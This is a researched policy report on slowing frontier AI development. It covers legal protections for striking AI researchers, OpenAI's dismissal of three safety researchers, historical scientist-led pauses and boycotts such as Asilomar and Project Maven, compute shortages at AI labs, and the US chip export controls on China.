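| Walk out together over pay, working conditions or the loss of their jobs to AI | Hire permanent replacements, but not dismiss the strikers |
| Walk out together because the lab broke labour law, for example by dismissing an organiser | Neither dismiss them nor replace them permanently |
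| Walk out together only because a model may endanger the public | Probably dismiss them |
| Stay at work but refuse capability projects, or deliberately work slowly | Usually dismiss them |

Astral Codex Ten points out that many safety demands also concern working conditions, including whistleblower protection and safety team staffing. Automated AI research threatens researchers' jobs, so a strike against it has a good claim to legal protection. However, a lab could settle the dispute by promising not to lay anyone off, and then automate its research as fast as before.

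A strike purely about danger to the public would be harder to protect. Researchers might argue that human extinction would worsen their working conditions, but Alexander expects this argument to fail, because extinction would affect everyone else just as badly. Criticising an employer in public can also be risky. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a television company that had dismissed technicians for attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a pay dispute at the time, but their leaflets did not mention it.

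The rule on partial strikes creates a problem for the conditional pledge. One option in the LessWrong proposal is for researchers to come to work and do only safety research. This may be one of the legally riskiest options, even though it sounds the least confrontational, because employees generally cannot stay on the payroll while choosing which of their assigned tasks to do. They would be legally safer if they stopped work completely.

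The Act excludes supervisors, too. A comment on *what if ai safety employees unionised*, another LessWrong post, notes that leading a team does not by itself make someone a supervisor. The test includes whether that person uses independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct others. Courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. Some of the senior researchers whose loss would most harm a lab may therefore have no protection under the Act.

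Even a successful case may take a long time. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, can order a company to reinstate people and pay their lost wages, but it cannot fine the company for dismissing them. Alexander thinks all this matters less for AI researchers than for other workers. He argues that they are worth tens of millions of dollars each and almost irreplaceable, so a lab would hesitate to dismiss dozens of them even where the law allows it.

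### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on cooperation beyond OpenAI. According to a letter the three later published, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a slowdown that lets safety research catch up. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had helped write a proposal for labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read.

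*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened. On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more capable but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

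OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has not publicly explained what else they did. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

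The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The three also say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation and put nothing in writing. Korbak says managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, but Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI told Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI later told the *Journal* that it did not object to the access itself.

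Outsiders cannot tell which side is right, and OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep its evidence private. Alexander thinks the accusations now look false and that the company was probably angry about the leak, but he does not prove it. thezvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who commented believed the researchers, though he allows that the company may have had to dismiss them.

The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true. Understanding AI notes that a company that had punished its critics would also deny it, so staff cannot learn from OpenAI's denial whether it is safe to speak. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Signal's role in the dismissals also matters to anyone planning a stoppage across several labs, because staff have been organising through encrypted chats. OpenAI says it had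 not approved the app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Alexander's point about irreplaceable researchers may still hold. OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers without losing much capability research, while dismissing 30 people from pretraining would set that research back far more. But the organisers of a stoppage are likely to come from safety teams, so a lab might be able to dismiss them before enough of their colleagues join.

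### Visas, shares and time

An unprotected strike is most dangerous for researchers on visas. Under federal immigration rules, H-1B workers do not lose their status merely by going on strike, but they can lose it if the company dismisses them. After a dismissal, they have up to 60 days to find another sponsor. The LessWrong proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

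Researchers who lose their jobs also lose their unvested stock. Most of Anthropic's staff are recent hires, and over half of their first stock award is probably still unvested. Early employees who have sold some of their stock can better afford a few months without pay, but they are more likely to be managers whom the Act does not protect.

Unions in other industries have negotiated solutions to several of these problems. The comment on *what if ai safety employees unionised* mentions strike funds, as well as contracts with immigration clauses, severance pay and stock that keeps vesting during a strike. A contract can also require the employer to show just cause for dismissing someone. Under such a clause, OpenAI would probably have had to prove its case against the three researchers to an independent arbitrator.

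The law requires a lab to negotiate a contract only with a union that has majority support, not with an informal group. Alexander expects AI staff to avoid unionizing, and American unions often need more than a year to reach a first contract. He warns that AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. In May, the conditional pledge's author agreed with a commenter that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

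## Have scientists' refusals delayed a technology before?

At least once, a whole field has voluntarily stopped work. In 1974 biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain genetic experiments, and everyone did. Physicists, Google employees and AI academics have also refused work they considered dangerous, but with much less effect on the technology. The number of people refusing doesn't explain the difference, since the physicists had thousands of supporters and plenty of other people were still willing to do the work.

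### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the new molecule into living *E. coli*. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that the biologist Robert Pollack warned Berg this could be dangerous, and Berg decided not to go ahead. His student Janet Mertz also gave up the work, although she had a real chance of becoming the first person to clone a gene.

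Berg's restraint did not stop gene cloning, but his group lost the discovery to Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was just down the hallway, and Cohen's collaborator Herbert Boyer. By March 1973 the two had cloned genes in bacteria using DNA that did not come from viruses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* concludes that Berg's restraint inadvertently gave them the opportunity.

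The collective pause was more effective. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind made bacteria resistant to antibiotics that they did not already resist. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Many scientists protested. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. Yet everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, though nobody was responsible for enforcing it.

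The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research under strict safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued guidelines in July 1976 that still prohibited some experiments.

The delay was small. The Library's history says the pause slowed progress "briefly", and research outside the two restricted categories could continue. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, but attribute this to the difficulty of the experiments. The dangers also turned out to be minimal, so regulators soon relaxed the rules. Nobody knows whether biologists would have kept up a pause of several years if the danger had been real. Grace thinks we can learn little about that from their success, because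 a complete halt would have been a far greater sacrifice.

Grace lists several reasons why the biologists managed to restrain themselves. The field was small and few companies were involved. Scientists feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last night at Asilomar, a law professor explained what might happen to them if their experiments hurt someone, which frightened many of them into agreeing on rules the next day. Once the guidelines existed, the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored them.

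Some people did have money at stake. Cohen had told Stanford's patent office about his invention a month before the letter appeared. But signing probably cost him little, because the letter did not restrict most uses of gene cloning.

### Mirror life

Proteins, DNA and many other biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, made of the opposite forms, might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. In December 2024, 38 researchers called for a halt to efforts to create such organisms, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

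Some of the scientists who refused had been trying to make mirror life themselves. Some had received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Supporters of the call write in Think Global Health that they know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of creating mirror life. If they are right, nearly everyone able to try has refused.

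It is too early to say that this has delayed anything, since Axios reported that creating mirror life was at least a decade away. Research that could make it easier continues, partly because mirror molecules may be useful as drugs. According to BBC Science Focus, a United Nations scientific advisory board noted in March 2026 that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to create. The World Health Organization (2026) said in February that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria.

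According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The supporters writing for Think Global Health want governments to do more. They argue that if mirror bacteria became feasible, it would be hard to stop a determined person from making them, even if most scientists had promised not to.

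### Physicists against "Star Wars"

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", was a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In 1985 scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed it, according to The Harvard Crimson (1985).

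A year after the campaign began, 6,500 people had signed the pledge, including 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments. Yet the programme's office that worked with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could afford to fund only 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. If the pledge had removed half of those proposals, the office would still have had five for every one it could fund, although it might have had to accept weaker ones.

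The programme's chief scientist, James Ionson, said most signers worked in fields irrelevant to missile defence. He had an obvious interest in playing down the protest, but Lisbeth Gronlund, one of its organisers, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

From the start, the organisers wanted to withhold scientists' endorsement as well as their labour. According to the pledge, which the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces, anyone who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme and help it win support in Congress. David Mermin of Cornell similarly told Physics Today that every application for funding would look like a scientific endorsement. The organisers therefore wanted legislators to see how little support the programme had among physicists. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, hired a polling company to interview 549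 randomly chosen physicists. Physics Today (1986) reported that the poll found nearly two opponents for every supporter. This result suggests that the signers' views were not unusual in their profession.

John Kogut, another organiser, later claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, but the project was also very expensive and technically doubtful, and the Cold War ended before anyone could have finished it. The pledge may have made Congress less willing to fund the shield, but its influence is hard to separate from these other causes.

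### Google and the Pentagon

Google signed the contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, in September 2017 as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). When staff learned of it in March 2018, several resigned and thousands signed a protest letter. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) puts the number of signatories at 3,000, while Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) puts it at about 4,000.

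Google announced in June that it would let the contract lapse, but it continued the work until March 2019, as The Intercept (2018) reported. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract.

Only a small minority of Google's employees had signed. Belfield attributes the signers' success partly to the shortage of AI specialists, who were hard to replace and could easily find other jobs. Google also depended on public goodwill, which made bad publicity more damaging than for a company that sells mainly to governments. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind belonged to Google, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with what a company did.

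The Pentagon found other suppliers. Several technology giants had wanted the original contract, according to The Intercept (2019). By December 2019 Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments, had reportedly taken over the work, as described in The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019). Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* relays a report that Microsoft and Amazon also stepped in. Changing suppliers may have delayed the Pentagon, but Google's staff did not stop the technology.

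Employees' influence at Google did not last either. In February 2025 the company removed its promise about weapons from its public principles. In April 2026 it made a deal with the Pentagon that allows any lawful use of its AI on classified networks. The letter against the deal eventually drew around 1,000 signatures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Management told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

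A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that Google had made it harder for staff to organise by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In 2024 Google fired about 28 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, and campaigners put the eventual total at about 50, according to HR NEWS. Sofia Liguori, who used machine learning to improve electricity grids at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. She had helped to organise protests there and concluded that petitions were not enough, saying "We should have gone on strike this year."

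Google's competitors made it harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had rejected them as a company, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. It turned to the other companies instead.

Protest had some effect at OpenAI. After at least one senior employee resigned over its Pentagon deal and some customers boycotted ChatGPT, Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". He said the company would renegotiate parts of it, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision to supply the military.

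### The KAIST boycott

In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. According to Fortune (2018), local media had reported that the centre would develop software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. The signers, who included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, refused to work with any part of KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". He quickly made that promise and they called off the boycott, according to a note above the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018).

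The signers were a tiny fraction of the world's AI researchers, and KAIST did not need to replace them because they were not building the alleged weapons. Their threat worked because KAIST had international ambitions, which would have suffered if it had lost the respect of prominent colleagues abroad. The boycott's organiser, Toby Walsh, had been asking for clarity since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, and KAIST answered properly only when the boycott was about to become public.

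However, the promise may have required KAIST to give up very little. The university denied ever intending to build autonomous weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. The promise's wording still allowed it to work on human-controlled weapons, and Hanwha could look for other partners. The boycott secured a public commitment, but there is no evidence that it delayed a weapon.

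### How frontier AI compares

Biologists restrained themselves under conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror life since 2024 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do the work | A small field | A few research groups | Thousands of people at competing labs in the US and China |
| Money at stake | Mostly public grants, with a first patent in preparation | Research grants and possible future drugs | Billions of dollars in revenue and stock |
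| Stage | A technique one or two years old | At least a decade from working | Products in wide use |
| What people gave up | Two kinds of experiment | One kind of organism | All work that makes models more capable |
| Who could enforce restraint | The NIH, through its grants | Public funders, if they chose to | Governments, through new laws |

The 1974 letter's narrow target may have helped most. A biologist could avoid the listed experiments and still have a full career in genetics, whereas a pretraining researcher who gives up capability research gives up her job. Naming the experiments in advance also left less room for excuses. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and the conference organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Leo Gao's pledge is open to the same bias.

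AI researchers could copy the biologists by refusing to use one dangerous technique, such as training models to reason in ways that people cannot read. They would give up much less than in a general stoppage, but they would also slow frontier development less, because labs would put the same people and chips into other methods. They would have to act before a lab's main product depended on the technique, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly may already do.

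Scientists can most easily refuse to work on a technology before it makes money, but that is also when they have the least evidence that it is dangerous. If Amodei is right that the AI models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, an early pause would have been easier but not very useful. By the time the models were worth studying, thousands of employees had fortunes that depended on them.

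Refusal can still work when someone else could do the job, if it persuades whoever controls the project to change their decision. Leaders at Google and KAIST changed course to avoid a damaging dispute, even though Google still had engineers for Maven and KAIST still had its weapons researchers. But they each controlled only one organisation, and others could continue the work. Staff who persuaded one frontier lab to pause would likewise delay frontier development only until its nearest rival caught up.

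A government could hold back every lab in its territory at once. The physicists had an advantage because Congress paid for missile defence and could weaken the programme by approving less money. Frontier labs raise most of their money from investors and customers, so Congress would have to pass a law against something companies are already doing, over the objections of people who profit from it.

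Belfield describes employees of American AI organisations as *veto players* in the debate over military AI, meaning that nothing could change without their agreement. Few of these organisations worked on autonomous weapons, so employees could help preserve the status quo by withholding consent. But labs already build more capable models every few months, so researchers who want them to slow down must persuade managers or legislators to change an established policy, which is harder than blocking a new one.

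## How do labs behave when compute is scarce?

Frontier labs already face an unplanned shortage of compute. They want more chips than manufacturers can make, so they have to decide which customers and projects go without. Those decisions offer some evidence of what a deliberate limit on compute might do.

### Where the shortage arises

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips from silicon wafers. A packaging process called CoWoS then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The finished chips need a data centre with electricity and a connection to the grid. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many chips a lab can use.

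TSMC was slow to expand. Its investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, nearly three years after the AI boom began, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved their main AI chips to TSMC's N3 process. SemiAnalysis expected demand to exceed N3's full capacity in the second half of the year, and thought TSMC would need at least two more years to catch up. TSMC has turned down requests for extra chips from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps produce Google's chips, according to reporting by The Information cited in Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*.

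Packaging capacity is just as scarce. By July, TSMC had sold all its CoWoS capacity for the rest of 2026, according to AI Central's *Sold Out*.

Memory may now be even scarcer. Each gigabit of HBM takes up wafer capacity that could make three to four gigabits of ordinary memory for phones and computers. In November the market research firm TrendForce forecast that HBM prices would rise by 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that the memory maker Micron has already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year and will not say when supply might match demand.

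The evidence on electricity is thinner. In April the head of a cloud company told the *Wall Street Journal* that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June the federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. New sites take years to build. OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio could eventually draw eight gigawatts, but its first phase will not open until 2028, according to Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*.

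Sam Altman suggested on November 16 that buildings could soon limit the labs more than chips do. He said several chipmakers were planning to sell huge volumes to the same few customers, who cannot open data centres fast enough to install all the chips, though supply was still behind demand in the short term. Altman buys chips, so he gains if suppliers worry about finding customers, just as memory makers gain when buyers worry about running out. Micron's signed contracts are stronger evidence than anyone's forecast. Memory and advanced wafers are probably the tightest limits in late 2026, with power and finished buildings close behind.

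### How a lab divides its compute

A lab can use the same kinds of chips for research and for serving users. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024. The reports gave $1 billion for research, a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI doubled by assuming two years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch AI combines them as $5 billion for research and development, nearly three-quarters of the total.

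The final training runs, which produce the released models, took up a small share of R&D compute spending at three labs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released. The OpenAI figures rest on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

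A lab that loses some of its compute could cut experiments to protect the final training run, which uses only a small part of the compute budget. Its next model would still arrive on time, but the lab would have fewer tested ideas to build on for the model after that. Someone tracking only release dates would miss this harm at first.

Newer figures show the two leading companies moving in opposite directions. The shares for 2024 and for Anthropic are shares of spending on compute.

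| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |

The figure for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figures combine the company's stock market filing with estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic reports what it spends on paying customers, but Tom's Hardware estimated the cost of free access to Claude. Anthropic also counts its own staff's use of Claude as research and development, and it does not disclose how it decides the split.

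OpenAI's compute budget grew quickly enough that research spending rose even as research's share fell and users' share increased. Its spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

### Who goes without

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's paying customers felt much of the effect of its compute shortage. The company's annualised sales had more than doubled in two months to $19 billion, and The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable because server capacity was not keeping up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described customers running into usage limits and outages. Some business clients left for competitors, according to Tech Brew.

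Anthropic wrote in its filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." Yet between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, while its spending on compute to serve paying customers rose 2.3-fold. It could have moved chips from research to customers who were ready to pay, but it mostly did not. This may be partly because it served each customer more cheaply. It earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

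Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect its research compute. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A lab that took too much compute from research to serve current users would soon have an outdated product, so a mild shortage is likely to worsen service for customers before it slows research.

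Google has rationed compute too. In March 2026 it told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. Google also tightened the limits on its own Gemini subscribers. AI Central reports that the shortfall disrupted several internal projects at Meta, which told employees to use fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). Meta had been using Gemini to moderate content and detect scams, and it moved some of that work to its own model, Muse Spark. As far as AI Central's report describes them, the disrupted projects mainly involved using AI rather than training Meta's next model.

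Releases delayed by chip shortages are harder to find. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman wrote that the company had run out of GPUs (the processors used for AI), and customers on its cheaper paid plan waited about a week longer than those on the most expensive one. The model already existed, so the wait did not delay the capability itself.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that it could improve a model more efficiently through the later stages of training, but making those stages much larger would have taken more time and compute. Competition probably led OpenAI not to wait. A shortage can therefore lead a lab to release a smaller model on schedule instead of a larger one late. OpenAI didn't miss any announced release date, though users might have had a more capable model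 if chips had been plentiful.

### How labs stretch their supply

Labs respond to scarcity partly by getting more work out of each chip. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical work by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Anthropic attributed both savings to lower prices and greater efficiency. It has also spent years on software that moves work between chips made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that this makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

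These savings free up chips for both research and customers. But people use a model more when it gets cheaper, so the shortage can persist even as efficiency improves.

Labs' largest response has been to buy compute further in advance. Anthropic says it commits to capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Tom's Hardware puts the deals in Anthropic's filing at $782 billion to $807 billion through 2036, a total that mixes firm minimums with optional and estimated amounts. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times.

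Suppliers help finance some of these purchases. Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or its data centre partner Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes this as a way to make the debt cheaper and attract more investors.

Such contracts could leave labs short of money instead of chips. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. If user demand stays flat, research could speed up at first. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so its researchers could use chips that customers no longer need at no extra cost. Research would suffer later if the company could no longer pay its bills.

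Anthropic is also trying to control more of its supply. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the buildings and power, and Anthropic leases the equipment inside them. It has held early talks with Samsung about a custom chip, which might do more work per watt or dollar. But Anthropic would still need scarce memory and a factory to make the chip, and Samsung has introduced quotas on some of its advanced production lines.

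Some labs rent compute from competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs built by Musk's xAI. *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute* reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool. Customers therefore noticed when the shortage eased. The original contracts were worth $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

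Google, which designs its own AI chips and owns one of the world's largest fleets of data centres, also rents 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. That is more than $11 per GPU-hour, several times the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed for an H100 in 2024. The chips may be newer and much faster, in which case the comparison exaggerates the rise in price, but a company with Google's resources would be unlikely to pay a competitor this much if it could get enough capacity elsewhere.

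### Has one lab's buying held back another?

If TSMC and the memory makers can't produce more this year, every chip one lab buys leaves fewer for the others. OpenAI has secured about 40% of the world's RAM production through agreements, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман определи като "ужасно" хората да имат RAM памет*, which relays Engadget. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks that if the labs' models keep improving at a similar pace, the lab with the most compute will eventually win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. That belief would give him a reason to buy chips early, if only to keep them from other labs.

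Nobody has measured such an effect on a rival's research. Some of the pressure falls on buyers outside the AI industry. The Indian Express' *'Terrible' to have RAM sitting in PCs* explains that AI companies get first access to memory through long-term deals, which raises prices for phone and laptop buyers. Phone makers have also been giving up capacity on TSMC's N3 lines. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of their share would be enough to make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's latest GPUs. As long as AI companies can outbid other industries, they can get some of their additional chips without taking them from each other.

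Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's compute use at the end of 2025 weaken the case that OpenAI's purchases crippled Anthropic. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
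| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI but still overtook it in the market for programming and office tools, and OpenAI has spent much of 2026 trying to catch up. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but was not competing for first place. Differences of this size evidently do not determine how the labs rank by themselves, though Anthropic might have moved even faster with as much compute as OpenAI.

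A lab's compute supplier can do it more damage than a competing buyer can. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it compute and also sell their own AI products, might "prioritize their own compute needs". Its later contracts with SpaceX are the easiest to cut off. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which the companies expect in December 2026. That is twice Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute in the first half of the year. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk could then cut off a large part of a competitor's supply within three months, although SpaceX would lose the income.

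The pace of the frontier depends on which labs get the chips. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five labs, and its parent company is now renting a large amount of it to Anthropic, which is much closer to the frontier. This may move the frontier forward even though the total amount of compute has not changed, just as it may when researchers leave a trailing lab for the leading one.

The total amount of compute keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, about quadrupling each year. Nvidia's revenue rose by 12% in one quarter of 2026. When labs call compute scarce, they mean that they have less than they could use, even if they have several times as much as a year earlier. Their behaviour since 2024 is therefore evidence of how they act when compute grows more slowly than they want, but it is little evidence of what they would do if their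 compute stopped growing or fell.

### Chinese labs under export controls

Chinese labs have faced a stricter limit on compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and has revised the rules several times, both tightening and loosening them. These restrictions are the closest thing to a test of what happens when someone outside a lab withholds compute.

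DeepSeek became the most famous case with its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the US export controls. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its engineers worked around this by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. They did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which take up less memory. They also designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one piece of text.

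DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many people still took the figure as proof that the controls had failed. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at the other three companies, DeepSeek's total R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Amodei had defended the controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was in line with the usual yearly fall in the price of a given capability. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Huang wants to sell chips in China and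 Amodei competes with Chinese labs.

The controls probably did make efficiency more valuable to DeepSeek, and its work on communication between chips addressed a problem the H800 had created. But American labs that faced no such restriction also made their models much cheaper over the same years. DeepSeek published its methods, so labs with more and better chips could use them too. Efficiency gains that everyone can copy help a lab with few chips do more, but they don't close the gap with a lab that has many.

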